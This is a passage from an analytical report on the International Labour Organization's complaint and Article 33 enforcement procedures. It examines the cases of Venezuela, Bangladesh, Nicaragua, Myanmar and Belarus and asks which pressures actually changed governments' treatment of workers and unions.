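- regular consultation with independent employers and unions, including on the minimum wage

The Commission set a deadline of 1 September 2020. The government did not accept the recommendations or take the case to the World Court. On 31 August, the day before the deadline, President Nicolás Maduro pardoned González, a miners' leader, and about 110 other people. The timing suggests a response to the Commission, but parliamentary elections were also due that December, and most of those pardoned were opposition politicians and activists. Álvarez stayed in prison until 2022.

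Employers gained the most. In July 2021 Vice-President Delcy Rodríguez attended Fedecámaras' annual assembly, which the government had shunned for years. The following spring the Governing Body agreed by consensus on ILO help for a new Social Dialogue Forum, according to Fedecámaras' *Consejo de Administración de la OIT aprueba decisión que permitirá su presencia* (2022). At the forum's third session, the government promised to create a technical body to develop a method for setting the minimum wage, according to ALnavío's *Venezuela busca consensos en el cálculo de los salarios*. The ILO had asked for nearly all of this, but Maduro's government also needed the employers because it was trying to revive private business after the economy collapsed.

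Workers gained much less. At the end of 2025 the minimum wage was still the 130 bolívares a month set in March 2022, which had fallen in value from about $30 to less than $1. The human rights group Provea (2026) found that the forum had stalled during 2025, and documented arbitrary detentions and temporary disappearances of trade unionists. It also faulted the government for not carrying out the Commission's recommendations. Citing the recommendations in this way is the kind of domestic use Tapiola had in mind, although here it has helped document workers' grievances without improving their treatment.

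In November 2025 the Governing Body deplored the lack of progress. The European Union regretted that Venezuela was still disputing decisions the Governing Body had made during the previous year.

In January 2026 US forces captured Maduro, and Rodríguez became acting president. Several union leaders left prison between January and March. On 8 April Rodríguez announced a new commission for labour dialogue, according to Venezuela's statistics institute (INE, 2026). The ILO recorded that a fifth session of the forum was due later that month and that consultations on the 2026 minimum wage had started. The Governing Body asked for more information by 21 September so it could return to the case in November. It welcomed the releases, but they followed a foreign military operation and a change of president, and had not happened in the five years after the Commission's deadline.

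### Why most complaints stop earlier

The ILO's 2016 review shows 30 complaints between 1934 and 2014, of which 12 led to a Commission. In the others, Governing Body members often preferred alternatives. A government that promises reform gives the Governing Body a reason to wait, and may accept ILO staff and advice that it would refuse after a Commission had condemned it. Some members also want to protect an ally, or worry that a precedent could be used against them.

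A government's promise of reform can end a complaint or leave it pending for years. The Governing Body closed the 2014 complaint against Qatar after the government agreed to work with the ILO on reforms. Worker delegates filed a complaint against Bangladesh in 2019 over labour inspection and union rights, and the government responded with a "road map" of reforms. In March 2026 the Governing Body welcomed an ordinance amending the labour act, which had been drawn up after discussions between government, employers and unions. It also put off any decision on a Commission until March 2027 or later. It had reason to keep the case open after the 2026 elections, because Bangladesh's ordinances lapse unless parliament adopts them.

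Guatemala also has a road map. PBI Canada's *International Labour Organization to report on Guatemala's compliance with ILO conventions* (2026) describes a mission of ILO, employer and union representatives planned for August 2025 to follow up on it. In November 2025, the Governing Body postponed its decision by another year.

Repeated postponement can put useful pressure on a government, but only while the government believes that a Commission might follow. Bangladesh has changed its law under that pressure, although it also depends on garment exports to Europe, where buyers and trade officials have pressed for the same reforms. In Venezuela, postponement mostly gave the government time.

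Saudi Arabia's case is at an earlier stage. The complaint cited five conventions, but in November 2025 the Governing Body accepted it only for the three that Saudi Arabia has ratified, on forced labour, the protection of wages and discrimination. It couldn't consider the allegations under the other two, on migrant workers and safety. In March 2026 it encouraged the two sides to keep talking and postponed the discussion to November 2026.

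The Governing Body found the complaint against Chile receivable in November 2025 and closed it the following March without appointing a Commission. It was the third complaint of its kind, and the ordinary supervisory procedures had dealt with the previous two. The Governing Body sent the allegations about union rights in practice to the Committee on Freedom of Association, where they could still be examined.

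An inquiry can be delayed even after a majority agrees to investigate, as happened with Nicaragua. The Governing Body decided on a Commission in March 2025 and appointed its members in June, with an Argentine chair and members from Colombia and Mexico. A year after the decision, the inquiry had not started. The European Union's *ILO Governing Body, 356th session* (2026) attributes the delay to member states' unpaid contributions, which had forced the ILO to cut costs, and supports an employers' amendment demanding that work begin without further delay. The Governing Body then approved a reduced budget of $810,244, with a fee of $350 a day for each member, and told the Commission to start.

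Nicaragua had given notice in February 2025 that it was leaving the ILO. If it has paid its dues, its membership will end in February 2027. It will still be bound by the conventions it ratified, and the Commission can still report, but the government will no longer have a delegation at the Conference to answer for the findings.

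## Did the first use of Article 33 end forced labour in Myanmar?

Article 33 is the ILO's last resort against a government that ignores a Commission of Inquiry's recommendations. The text neither lists nor excludes specific measures. It requires only that they aim to make the state comply, which implies that they should end once it does.

ILO members first used Article 33 in 2000, against Myanmar. Forced labour became less common in parts of the country over the next decade, but it had not ended when the ILO lifted its last measures in 2013.

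### The complaint of 1996 and the report of 1998

Myanmar, known as Burma until 1989, ratified the Forced Labour Convention (No. 29) in 1955. At the June 1996 Conference, 25 worker delegates filed an Article 26 complaint against it. The International Confederation of Free Trade Unions (ICFTU), a forerunner of the ITUC, coordinated the complaint, according to IndustriALL's *Burma Slammed By UN Body Over Labour Abuses*. In March 1997 the Governing Body set up a Commission of Inquiry, which reported in July 1998.

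The Commission found "abundant evidence" that officials and soldiers forced civilians to work throughout the country, according to the US Department of Labor's *2000 Update on Forced Labor and Forced Relocations* (2000). Villagers carried supplies for troops, built and maintained army camps, farmed, cut timber, and built roads and railways, sometimes for the profit of private individuals. Convention 29 allows some compulsory work, such as military service or help in an emergency, but the Commission decided that none of the Convention's exceptions covered these tasks. It called the practice "widespread and systematic" (quoted in IndustriALL, 2000).

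The report includes 246 interviews, mostly with members of ethnic minorities such as the Karen, Shan and Rohingya, according to the ILO's *Governing Body of the International Labour Office*, a collection of papers on the case. This evidence is therefore strongest for the border regions. But the ICFTU later sent the ILO copies of several hundred written orders in which civil and military officials told village heads to supply workers. These orders are hard to reconcile with the government's claim that the allegations came largely from "misconceptions and misunderstandings".

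The Commission made three recommendations:

- amend the laws that allowed forced labour, chiefly the Village Act and the Towns Act
- stop the practice through public instructions to all levels of the army and to the population, with no reliance on secret directives
- punish offenders under section 374 of the Penal Code, which already made forced labour a crime

On 14 May 1999 the home ministry issued Order 1/99, telling officials not to use their powers under the two acts. The acts stayed in force, and the order was to last only until "any further directive". The order also allowed forced labour in circumstances the Commission considered unjustifiable. Seven weeks later, the US embassy found that the government had not printed the order in its official gazette. The embassy also reported allegations that about 1,000 people a day had been building a 20-mile road near Mandalay since June. According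 to IndustriALL, when asked whether it had told the media about its directives, the government replied that many Burmese were illiterate and too poor to own radios.

### Exclusion in 1999, a resolution in 2000

On 17 June 1999 the Conference declared Myanmar's conduct "grossly incompatible" with the principles of ILO membership. It ended ILO technical help to the government and stopped inviting it to ILO meetings, except for help or meetings on carrying out the Commission's recommendations. Cuba objected that the Conference had no power to impose sanctions and, with Mexico's support, asked for a separate vote on these two measures, which the Conference refused. Cuba's objection had some basis, because the Constitution does not let members suspend a state for breaking a convention. But the Conference had withdrawn services, and Myanmar kept its seat and vote.

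The 1999 resolution came from worker and employer delegates, but action under Article 33 has to start with the Governing Body. In March 2000 the Governing Body used the article for the first time, proposing a set of measures to that June's Conference. An ILO mission went to Yangon in late May. On its last day, 27 May, three days before the Conference opened, the labour minister wrote to the Director-General suggesting that the government would act.

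Delegates found the letter encouraging but noted that the facts had not changed. They therefore approved the measures in principle and delayed them until 30 November. The measures would then take effect unless the Governing Body was satisfied that Myanmar had adopted laws and administrative steps detailed enough to make some or all of them unnecessary. The United Nations' *Pedido de la Organización Internacional del Trabajo de inclusión de un tema* (2001) reprints the resolution, which had five main parts:

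| Addressed to | Measure |
|---|---|
| Conference Committee | Hold a special sitting on Myanmar every year until it complies |
| Governments, employers and unions | Review relations with Myanmar, take appropriate measures so that it cannot use them to continue or extend forced labour, and report to the Governing Body |
| International organisations | Review cooperation with Myanmar and quickly end any activity that could directly or indirectly support forced labour |
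| UN Economic and Social Council | Discuss the case in July 2001, with a view to similar recommendations to governments and UN agencies |
| ILO Director-General | Report on the results and tell other organisations about any progress |

The Conference also authorised the Director-General to help Myanmar comply if it asked.

The Conference did not impose an embargo, and its appeal to governments named no product, company or industry. After a review, one government could decide that clothes from private factories had nothing to do with forced labour and go on importing them, while another could ban all Burmese goods because export earnings helped to pay for the army. Both would have followed the recommendation. The Conference set no test for judging a member's review, and a member that did nothing faced no penalty.

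The delay gave Myanmar five months to avoid the measures. An ILO mission visited again from 20 to 26 October, and on 27 October the government issued a second order, which made officials who imposed forced labour liable to punishment. The Governing Body decided on 16 November that this was not enough. Russia, China, Malaysia and India voted against the decision. Myanmar could turn to its neighbours China and India for trade if Western governments reduced theirs.

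### What members did

Britain had pushed for the resolution, but its response was modest. According to Hansard (2001), a minister wrote to British employers' and workers' groups in February 2001, asking them to tell their members about the decision and consider how to carry it out. In March, more than three months after the measures took effect, the government was still considering what else it could do. It wanted to avoid disturbing talks between the generals and Aung San Suu Kyi, the opposition leader. It had already asked Premier Oil, the largest British investor, to leave Myanmar. Premier left in 2002 through a deal with Petronas, Malaysia's state oil company.

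The European Community withdrew Myanmar's reduced tariffs because of forced labour in 1997, three years before the resolution. The United States banned new investment the same year. In 2003, after a mob attacked Suu Kyi's convoy and the authorities detained her, Congress also banned Burmese imports. Congress cited the ILO's resolution in the law, but the attack was the immediate cause.

The UN's response was weaker. In May 2001 the Economic and Social Council put off deciding whether to add the case to its agenda (*Decision 2001/216*, 2001). In July it took note of the ILO's discussions and of a planned ILO mission (*Resolution 2001/20*, 2001). The Conference had hoped that the Council would make its own appeal to governments.

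The ILO's own diplomacy gave members a reason to wait, because each new mission or agreement suggested that Myanmar might be about to change. In November 2003 the Governing Body postponed a proposal to "reactivate" the measures. In March 2005 it concluded that the measures had never lapsed and that Myanmar had made too little progress to justify further delay. The follow-up to the toughest measure the ILO had ever adopted consisted of letters the Director-General sent that June and July, asking members what they had done. Governments including Australia, Canada, Poland and Sudan replied, as did union confederations in Italy and Azerbaijan.

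### A liaison officer, and prison for people who complained

Sir Ninian Stephen, a former governor-general of Australia, led a high-level ILO team to Myanmar in 2001. Afterwards the Governing Body asked for a lasting ILO presence there. The government accepted a liaison officer on 19 March 2002, after negotiations that VOA's *Text of ILO Agreement With Burma* (2002) describes as "extended and sometimes difficult". The officer would have the same status as a UN official of similar rank, and the work would cover everything relevant to eliminating forced labour.

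In May 2003 the ILO and Myanmar's government agreed on a plan that included a facilitator, an independent person who would help victims seek redress. Three days later Aung San Suu Kyi's convoy was attacked, and the ILO put the plan on hold because it doubted that victims could use it safely.

In March 2004, the ILO obtained a copy of a court judgment sentencing nine people in Myanmar to death for treason. The court had cited contacts with the ILO as evidence against some of them. In May, the Supreme Court reduced one of the sentences to transportation for life and two others to three years in prison.

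People kept coming forward despite this. The ILO's *Special sitting to examine developments concerning the question of the observance* (2004) reports that the liaison officer, Richard Horsey, had received 40 complaints that year by the end of May 2004. He passed 21 of them to a government committee. In one, villagers from Rakhine State alleged that an army battalion had made them and about 800 others build embankments. Seven complaints concerned boys aged 13 to 16 whom the army had allegedly forced to enlist. The defence ministry said those it had traced were adults when they joined, but Horsey had seen birth certificates and other original documents showing they were not.

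The committee had upheld none of the allegations. In one case it called the claim unfounded, yet the authorities removed the district chairman for "being a burden to the people". Horsey also knew of cases where officials had stopped forced labour after he raised it. Complaining to the ILO could therefore help a village, but the government would not admit that anyone had broken the law.

By late 2004 the committee had rejected all 38 cases that Horsey had sent it. Six people had also gone directly to court under section 374. The courts rejected three of these cases and jailed two of the complainants for six months each for defamation. In January 2005 a court imprisoned two village officials after a complaint by a villager, Su Su Nway, but by October she was in prison too. That year Horsey received death threats, as did Léon de Riedmatten, a former acting liaison officer who served informally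 as facilitator, according to UN News' *Myanmar* (2005).

### The World Court threat and the 2007 agreement

In June 2006 the Conference raised the possibility of asking the World Court for an advisory opinion on Myanmar and Convention 29. The government released Su Su Nway and announced a six-month halt to prosecutions over complaints it considered false. Negotiations over a complaints mechanism began in October but had produced no agreement when the Governing Body met in November. The Governing Body then put legal options, including the World Court, on its March 2007 agenda, as UN News' *Ban Ki-moon hails new agreement on victims of forced labour in Myanmar* (2007) reports. It also asked the Director-General to send papers to the UN Security Council for its discussions of Myanmar.

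On 26 February 2007 the government signed the Supplementary Understanding, which let victims complain to the liaison officer in confidence. The officer assessed whether each complaint involved forced labour and sent those that did to a government working group for investigation and action. The government promised not to prosecute complainants. The agreement began as a one-year trial, which the two sides renewed annually. The Governing Body suspended the plan to go to the Court.

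The threat of seeking an advisory opinion from the Court probably influenced this decision. China and Russia had vetoed a Security Council resolution on Myanmar in January, so the government signed when it had less reason to fear the Council. But an advisory opinion would have carried no penalty, and the generals may have just wanted to end a dispute that came up at every ILO meeting.

By June 2007 the liaison officer had received 25 complaints. International Business Times, citing a report by Horsey's successor, Steve Marshall, later gave the count as 152. Marshall warned that this figure did not show how common forced labour was. Complainants and the people helping them still faced harassment, and officials, especially soldiers, were almost never punished.

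The mechanism worked better for underage soldiers. *Child soldier complaints on rise, says ILO* (Than Thike Oo, 2011) reports that Marshall received 12 complaints about them in 2007 and that ten of the boys got out. Complaints had risen by 2011. Marshall attributed the rise to greater awareness of the ILO's role, though most people still did not know they could complain.

The army's crackdown on the mass protests of September 2007 showed how fragile the arrangement was. Afterwards the Governing Body called for the release of people detained for helping with complaints, including Su Su Nway, whom the authorities had rearrested. A 2008 ILO review concluded that the mechanism could bring relief to individuals and warn officials, but was poorly suited to the worst violations in remote areas. It also did not address the causes of forced labour, including the army's "self-reliance" policy. The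 policy required units in the field to find much of their own food and labour, so resolving one villager's complaint did not remove a battalion's need for porters and crops.

### Changes in law, and the lifting of the measures

The orders of 1999 and 2000 restricted forced labour without repealing the laws that allowed it. Myanmar's 2008 constitution banned it, but made an exception for duties that the state assigns in the public interest. Officials could have described work on most of the roads and embankments in the ILO's files as such a duty.

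The main legal changes came after the military handed power in 2011 to a nominally civilian government under Thein Sein, a former general. In early 2012 parliament replaced the Village Act and the Towns Act and made imposing forced labour an offence under the new law. The Commission had asked for this "without delay" in its first recommendation, almost 14 years earlier. In March 2012 the government and the ILO agreed on a strategy to eliminate all forms of forced labour by 2015.

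Union rights expanded at about the same time. Worker delegates filed a separate complaint under Convention 87 in June 2010. The Governing Body postponed its decision on whether to appoint a Commission of Inquiry and asked to see Myanmar's draft law on labour organisations. Parliament passed the law in October 2011, and by May 2014 the government recognised 766 unions in three main groupings with about 65,700 members. Membership was small for a country of some 50 million people, but the generals had allowed no independent unions.

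On 13 June 2012 the Conference ended the 1999 restrictions, lifted most of the 2000 measures and suspended for one year its call to review relations with Myanmar (ILO 2012). Suu Kyi, by then a member of parliament, addressed the Conference the next day. On 18 June 2013 delegates lifted the remaining measures. The ILO's *102nd International Labour Conference* (2013) attributes this to progress in Myanmar. The Director-General was to keep reporting until forced labour was gone, so the Conference ended the measures while Myanmar was still in breach. Under the Constitution, a government that claims full compliance can ask for a new Commission to verify it, but the delegates made a political decision to reward improvement.

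### Where forced labour declined, and where it continued

No survey measured forced labour across Myanmar before and after the resolution. The ICFTU estimated in 2000 that forced labour affected more than a million people, but no comparable later figure exists. The evidence comes from refugees, local monitors, unions and the ILO's own visits, and each source covered different places.

Amnesty International had reported a decline in forced labour in central Burma before the resolution. Forced labour was still common in the seven surrounding ethnic minority states, where three-quarters of the Karenni and Shan refugees Amnesty interviewed in February 1999 had been made to work on roads and other projects. Publicity around the Commission may have contributed to the decline in central Burma, but Article 33 cannot have started it.

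There is some evidence that the resolution had an effect in one township in Karen State. The military had ordered women there to carry water down from the mountains every day for forced labourers building roads and bridges. ITUC-AP's *Hope under siege* (2025) reports that soon after the resolution the order ended and soldiers took over the work. The account is specific, but it covers only one township, and the township's head gave it about 25 years later to the union leader who wrote the publication and was campaigning for a new Article 33 resolution.

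Horsey judged in late 2004 that there had been "some improvements" since the Commission's report, but that forced labour was still widespread and was particularly serious in border areas with many troops. That May, he had travelled through Chin State without an escort and photographed households widening the main road through two towns. Field groups described worse forced labour where the army was fighting. In 2006 the Karen Human Rights Group, which collects villagers' testimony, reported systematic forced labour in Thaton District as the army tried to control the area.

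Myanmar missed the 2015 target. In March of that year the Governing Body considered a draft decision noting that Myanmar had not yet carried out several fundamental parts of the plan and calling for steps to prosecute offenders. In 2018 a UN fact-finding mission reported that soldiers were still using forced labour in Kachin and Shan States, where they were fighting ethnic armed groups. The 2007 agreement expired at the end of that year. According to the state-run Myanmar Digital Newspaper, a national complaints body replaced it in February 2020. Villagers then had to take complaints against soldiers to this body, which the government had set up.

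### Which pressures made a difference?

The ILO's influence is easiest to see in the timing of the government's concessions.

| Date | Government's step | ILO meeting that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 1999 | Order 1/99 | Conference in June |
| 27 May 2000 | Minister's letter promising action | Conference, three days later |
| 27 October 2000 | Second order against forced labour | Governing Body vote on 16 November |
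| 19 March 2002 | Agreement on a liaison officer | Governing Body, the same week |
| 27 May 2003 | Joint plan with a facilitator | Conference in June |
| 26 February 2007 | Complaints mechanism | Governing Body in March |
| 16 March 2012 | Strategy to end forced labour by 2015 | Governing Body, the same month |

Seven dates in a row is a strong pattern, even though the ILO's main bodies meet three times a year, so some would have fallen before a meeting by chance, and negotiators often settle at the last minute. The government was evidently trying to influence what delegates decided. But a ministry in the capital could take all of these steps by signing a paper. The conduct of army units, which had their own need for labour, shows no similar pattern.

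The effects of the resolution are hard to separate from those of the ILO's presence in the country. Myanmar accepted the liaison officer while the Article 33 measures were in force, and the complaints mechanism while it faced the threat of the Court. The officer then raised individual cases with specific officials, which a resolution could not do. Maupain (2005), in *Is the ILO Effective in Upholding Labour Rights?*, used Myanmar to examine the ILO's effectiveness. He had visited the country for the ILO in 2004, and he later led the mission that opened the negotiations of October 2006. His chapter came out before the complaints mechanism and the legal changes of 2012, so it can't show how much the ILO contributed to either.

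American and European sanctions were less directly connected with forced labour. The US import ban mostly hit garment factories, whereas the forced labour involved villagers carrying army supplies and building roads. Sanctions may have reduced the state's income, but a poorer army that had to feed itself could have had more reason to take labour without paying. They probably had more effect on the law. Henry, who interviewed union leaders and ILO officials in Myanmar, found that union campaigning had made compliance with ILO standards a key condition for lifting sanctions, and that this led the new government to let independent unions form. His interviewees had reason to emphasise their own part, but the EU's conduct supports his account. When it restored reduced tariffs for Myanmar in 2013, it backdated them to 13 June 2012, the day of the ILO's vote. Myanmar's labour ministry also welcomed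 the end of the last ILO measures as a boost to trade and investment, according to Michaels (2013).

That makes the 2000 resolution more important than the letters and reviews that followed it would suggest. By itself it did Myanmar little economic harm, but once Western governments had tied market access to the ILO's judgment, an ILO vote could affect the country's trade.

Sanctions and the resolution can't explain why the government changed course in 2011, since both had been in place for years. The military had planned a transition under a constitution it wrote itself, which reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for its officers. Some of its leaders also wanted to depend less on China, which required better relations with the West. The political opening best explains how quickly the laws changed, since parliament passed in months what the generals had put off for more than a decade.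 The ILO's demands shaped what the new laws contained, because its recommendations and draft strategy were ready when the government wanted them.

Ceasefires probably did more than any law to reduce the worst abuses in some border areas. The government signed one with the main Karen armed group in January 2012, and the army needed fewer porters when it wasn't fighting. But fighting had resumed in Kachin State in June 2011, and forced labour continued there under the same new laws. The army still controlled its own budget, courts and recruitment, and the ILO could reach soldiers only through a government that did not command them. In February 2021 the army overthrew that government, and a second Commission of Inquiry later found that the army was using forced labour again.

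## What have the later Article 33 resolutions on Belarus and Myanmar changed?

The Conference first invoked Article 33 against Myanmar in 2000, then against Belarus in June 2023 and Myanmar's new military rulers in June 2025. Neither government has carried out the recommendations that the later resolutions were meant to enforce. Both have freed some union leaders, but the clearest cases in Belarus followed a deal with the United States.

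### Belarus: from the 2004 inquiry to the 2023 resolution

Belarus ratified Conventions 87 and 98 in 1956, when it was a Soviet republic with its own ILO seat. After independence, small independent unions formed alongside the Federation of Trade Unions of Belarus (FPB), which descends from the official Soviet unions. Worker delegates filed a complaint in 2000, and in 2004 a Commission of Inquiry found that the state had interfered in the FPB and obstructed the independent unions. One obstacle was a rule requiring a union to have a legal address, usually at the workplace, which let an employer block a union by refusing it a room.

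For the next 16 years the government made only small changes, enough to keep the ILO in talks with it. It let the main independent confederation, the Belarusian Congress of Democratic Trade Unions (BKDP), sit on national tripartite councils. In 2015 it dropped a rule that a new union had to enrol a tenth of a workplace's employees, but it kept the address requirement. The EU withdrew Belarus's reduced tariffs in 2007 over its treatment of unions, but this didn't resolve the dispute either.

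The crackdown came after the presidential election of August 2020, which Alexander Lukashenko claimed to have won. Thousands of workers left the FPB in protest, according to Salidarnast, a group run by exiled Belarusian trade unionists. *The Usurper Is Being Beaten On All Fronts*, published by the opposition news site Charter 97, reported that the Conference Committee found no meaningful progress on the 2004 recommendations in June 2021. In April 2022 police arrested the BKDP's leaders, including its president, Aliaksandr Yarashuk, a member of the ILO Governing Body. A court later sentenced him to four years in prison.

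In July 2022 the Supreme Court dissolved the BKDP and its four member unions. Convention 87 forbids governments to dissolve unions by administrative order, so Belarus can argue that it complied because a court ordered the dissolution. That defence depends on the court being independent, and the 2004 Commission had already asked Belarus for an impartial and independent judiciary.

In March 2023 the Governing Body froze all ILO engagement with Belarus except work to secure compliance, according to Scoop's *Belarus*. On 12 June the Conference adopted an Article 33 resolution on Belarus by 301 votes to 54, with 108 abstentions, according to Salidarnast's *The ILC adopted a resolution on Belarus* (2023). Delegates called on Belarus to admit an ILO mission urgently. They also invited governments, employers and unions to ensure that the Belarusian government could not use its relations with them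 to continue the violations, as FIDH's *Belarus* explains.

### What Belarus and other governments have done since

The ILO's *Follow-up to the resolution concerning the measures recommended by the Governing Body* (2025) reprints a long defence that the Belarusian government sent it in January 2025. The government argued that the 2020 protests had nothing to do with union rights, because the protesters wanted the president's resignation and a new election, and that no union had given notice of a strike. It added, much as China does about its own prisoners, that the courts had convicted the unionists of extremism and similar crimes, and that national law did not allow it to send the ILO the judgments.

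The Belarusian government is partly right about the protests, since the ILO's committees do not protect purely political strikes. That might justify a penalty for a particular strike, but not dissolving every independent union in the country. The government also notes that the number of registered union organisations rose from 26,424 in October 2020 to 28,157 four years later. Any growth after July 2022 must have been in unions the state tolerates, so the increase is weak evidence of freedom to organise.

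According to the BKDP, the law has become harsher since the resolution. In December 2024 ministers made spreading "extremist" material a ground for removing children from their parents. A bill that reached parliament the same month would bar people convicted of extremism from working with children, even after their convictions lapse. Courts have used such charges against union activists, so both measures could affect them.

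In September 2025 Lukashenko freed 52 prisoners, including Yarashuk and another union leader, Hienadz Fiadynich. The United States agreed at the same time to lift sanctions on the Belarusian state airline. The ILO had been demanding the two union leaders' release since 2022 and may have helped keep attention on them, but the airline deal best explains the timing. Belarus expelled both men, kept their passports and stopped their pensions. In March 2026 the Governing Body was still urging it to return the passports and resume the pensions.

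The ILO appointed a special envoy for Belarus in June 2025, according to Reform.news' *European Economic and Social Committee Holds Debate on Trade Union Situation*. The envoy, the Brazilian judge Lelio Bentes Corrêa, was to visit detained unionists, work for their release and explore how the BKDP could regain recognition, but the government has refused to engage with him. In March 2026 the Governing Body voted 40 to 2, with 8 abstentions, to ask the government again to admit a humanitarian mission and a tripartite one, according to Salidarnast's *The ILO Governing Body calls on Belarus to cooperate*.

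Bentes Corrêa told the Conference Committee's special sitting on 6 June 2026 that 25 years of monitoring had ended in deadlock. He counted more than 50 union activists under criminal prosecution, at least 19 of them in detention, and said that Vatslau Areshka had gone blind in prison. In January 2025 the BKDP had listed 30 people, including some whose movements the state only restricted and leaving out at least seven whom publicity might endanger. Comparing the two counts therefore can't establish whether repression has eased.

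Salidarnast's *Prisons, the FPB and the sham 'social dialogue' were once again discussed* gives the unions' account of the sitting. The deputy labour minister, Aleh Takun, called the use of Article 33 "the most unjust and erroneous decision" in the ILO's history. Russia, China, Iran, Venezuela and Turkmenistan sided with Belarus, while its critics included the EU, Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. Weeks earlier, the Belarusian Foreign Ministry had asked for the decision to be revoked, claiming that the ILO had assessed its reforms positively, but the Committee of Experts had deplored a "total lack of progress" in late 2024.

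Other governments have reported little action. Thailand was the only member state to describe its response in the round of replies the ILO published in March 2025. It promised not to return people to danger, and noted that no Belarusian had yet asked it for protection.

Norway went further in October 2026, when its tripartite ILO committee met exiled unionists from Belarus and Myanmar to discuss how to apply the resolutions. Bart (2026) describes the meeting in *Belarusian trade union representatives discuss implementation of ILO Article 33 in Oslo* and concludes that nothing fundamental had changed inside Belarus.

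### Myanmar: the coup, the inquiry and the 2025 resolution

Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021 and within weeks declared 16 labour organisations illegal. The Governing Body set up a Commission of Inquiry on its own initiative in 2022. The Commission reported in 2023 that the military was persecuting union leaders, restricting speech and assembly, and systematically forcing residents to work for the army. It found that military rule had a "disastrous impact" on basic liberties, according to Fortify Rights' *International Labour Organization governing body adopts landmark measures to address abuses* (2025).

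The Commission made 11 recommendations, including ending violence against unionists, ending forced recruitment and restoring civilian government. The last is unusual for a labour inquiry, and it gives some support to the military's complaint that the ILO is interfering in politics. But the Commission's reasoning is easy to follow, because a union can't work freely where soldiers can arrest its officers at will.

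Convention 29 exempts compulsory military service for purely military work, so the conscription that Myanmar's army began enforcing in 2024 does not automatically breach it. The Governing Body has therefore demanded an end to recruitment "contrary to Convention No. 29", including the recruitment of children.

On 1 November 2024 the Governing Body decided to act on Myanmar under Article 33, and on 19 March 2025 it decided which measures to propose, according to Myanmar Labour News' *Statement welcoming the decision of the 353rd session of the Governing Body* (2025). The building workers' federation BWI (2025) welcomed the draft but objected to a suggestion that the ILO might send a mission to review the military's steps. Its worry is understandable because earlier missions had delayed action.

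The Conference adopted the resolution on 5 June 2025 by consensus, although China, Russia, Belarus and Laos objected. In the resolution, the Conference asked governments, employers and unions to:

- review their relations with the military authorities, so that these cannot use them to continue the violations
- act against the supply of military equipment, including jet fuel, and against the free flow of funds to the military
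- respect non-refoulement, the rule against sending people back to a country where they face persecution

It also provided for yearly special sittings and continued monitoring by the Director-General. The request about jet fuel is more specific than anything in the 2000 resolution, and a government can find out fairly easily whether its companies sell or insure jet fuel bound for Myanmar. Opposition from China and Russia, two of the army's main arms suppliers, weakens the resolution.

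### What members did about Myanmar

The US-ASEAN Business Council's *The ILO Invocation of Article 33 on Myanmar* (2025) reports that no member state had reported changing its approach a week after the vote on Myanmar, although the EU, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had voiced support. Myanmar's opposition National Unity Government, unions and business representatives formed a committee to map companies with military ties.

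In November 2025 the Governing Body noted the "continued absence of any concrete action" by Myanmar's military. It repeated its call for members to review their relations and asked for a mechanism to document violations. The ILO's annual account of the Governing Body's work covers that debate and the one in March 2026, and names no government that had cut a trade, financial or military link in response. Members may have done more than this summary records, but it would probably include a major change of policy. The Governing Body asked members to send information on their measures by 21 September 2026, for its November session.

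The EU has backed full implementation of the resolution at every meeting, yet it still lets Myanmar's goods enter duty-free under Everything But Arms, its scheme for the poorest countries. In late 2025 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to guarantee that the scheme did not benefit the junta, or else to suspend it temporarily. The EU followed the ILO's lead when it restored these preferences in 2013, but the 2025 vote has not yet led it to withdraw them.

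The military's labour ministry dismissed any effect of the resolution on business, according to Eleven Myanmar's *Ministry of Labour dismisses impact of ILO resolution on Myanmar businesses* (2025), but warned that the measures could worsen social and labour conditions. It also pointed to a national complaint mechanism it had set up in August 2024.

Myanmar's military released three prominent unionists and labour rights defenders in October 2025, one of whom the Commission had named, and nine more in February 2026, according to the European Union. Both releases came the month before a Governing Body session, much like the paper concessions of the early 2000s. Two releases are weak evidence that the sessions prompted them, though, and the army also wanted foreign governments to accept the elections it was holding in December and January. The Governing Body judged the releases too limited to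 show real engagement. It had asked for releases without use of section 401 of the criminal procedure code, which allows the authorities to attach conditions and return people to prison.

The ILO itself is exposed to pressure in Myanmar. In November 2025 the Governing Body had to ask the military not to restrict the ILO's bank account there and to grant visas to its staff. The office would find it hard to document forced labour confidentially if the military, which is under investigation, could block its funds.

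Myanmar's authorities had no accredited delegation at the special sitting on 6 June 2026, so nobody answered for them. In a statement published by the EEAS, the EU said conditions had deteriorated over the year, citing reports of forced labour by the army and several armed groups. A year after the resolution, the ILO was still preparing its monitoring mechanism.

Pressure on Myanmar increased in November 2026. The Confederation of Trade Unions Myanmar complained to the ILO about a requirement that migrant workers send home 25 per cent of their wages, and it expects a wider discussion in February 2027 (Aung Naing, *Myanmar labour union files ILO complaint over junta's tax and remittance demands*, 2026). On 19 November the World Court ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017 (ABC News, *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide*, 2026).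 That case did not come through the ILO, but five days later IndustriALL renewed the call to end the EU's trade benefits for Myanmar (*EU Myanmar trade*, 2026).

### Pressure or cooperation?

Supporters of Article 33 argue that the gentler procedures had achieved all they could. Belarus had appeared before the Conference Committee 13 times, and the government had undone the results of years of dialogue, including the BKDP's place on the national councils. Technical cooperation works only when the authorities are willing to discuss the substance, a point Bentes Corrêa made about his own mandate.

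Opponents say that such resolutions are political and close off dialogue. Governments under criticism make this argument most loudly, so it should be treated with care. A stronger version is that an ILO officer on the spot can do things a resolution can't, as the first Myanmar case showed, and that Belarus now refuses to deal with the envoy. But the freeze on Belarus left room for work on compliance, and the ILO still operates in Myanmar, so members could adopt the resolutions without ending all help.

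The harder disagreement, among people who all want the military gone, is about money. Fulcrum's *The International Labour Organisation Has New Options to Push Myanmar’s Regime* (2025) uses rice as an example. Rice exporters must bring their dollars home and sell them at a rate the regime sets too low, losing about 30 per cent of a shipment's value in kyat, the local currency. Farmers therefore get less for their crop, and only buyers with the regime's permission can obtain the dollars. An embargo would deprive the military of those dollars, but it would also deprive farmers of their export market.

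IndustriALL (2026) cites the same controls but reaches the opposite conclusion about clothing, and wants brands to leave Myanmar and the EU to end its trade preferences. It told the June sitting that the regime requires factories to convert foreign earnings within 24 hours, that some 450,000 garment workers earn under $100 a month, and that factories pass personal data to the army, which exposes workers to conscription. Khaing Zar and Høie (2026), an exiled Myanmar union leader and IndustriALL's general secretary, report that garment exports fell from more than $5 billion in 2023 to $4.46 billion in 2024. Other unions have hesitated to endorse broad sanctions because women with few alternatives hold most of the jobs.

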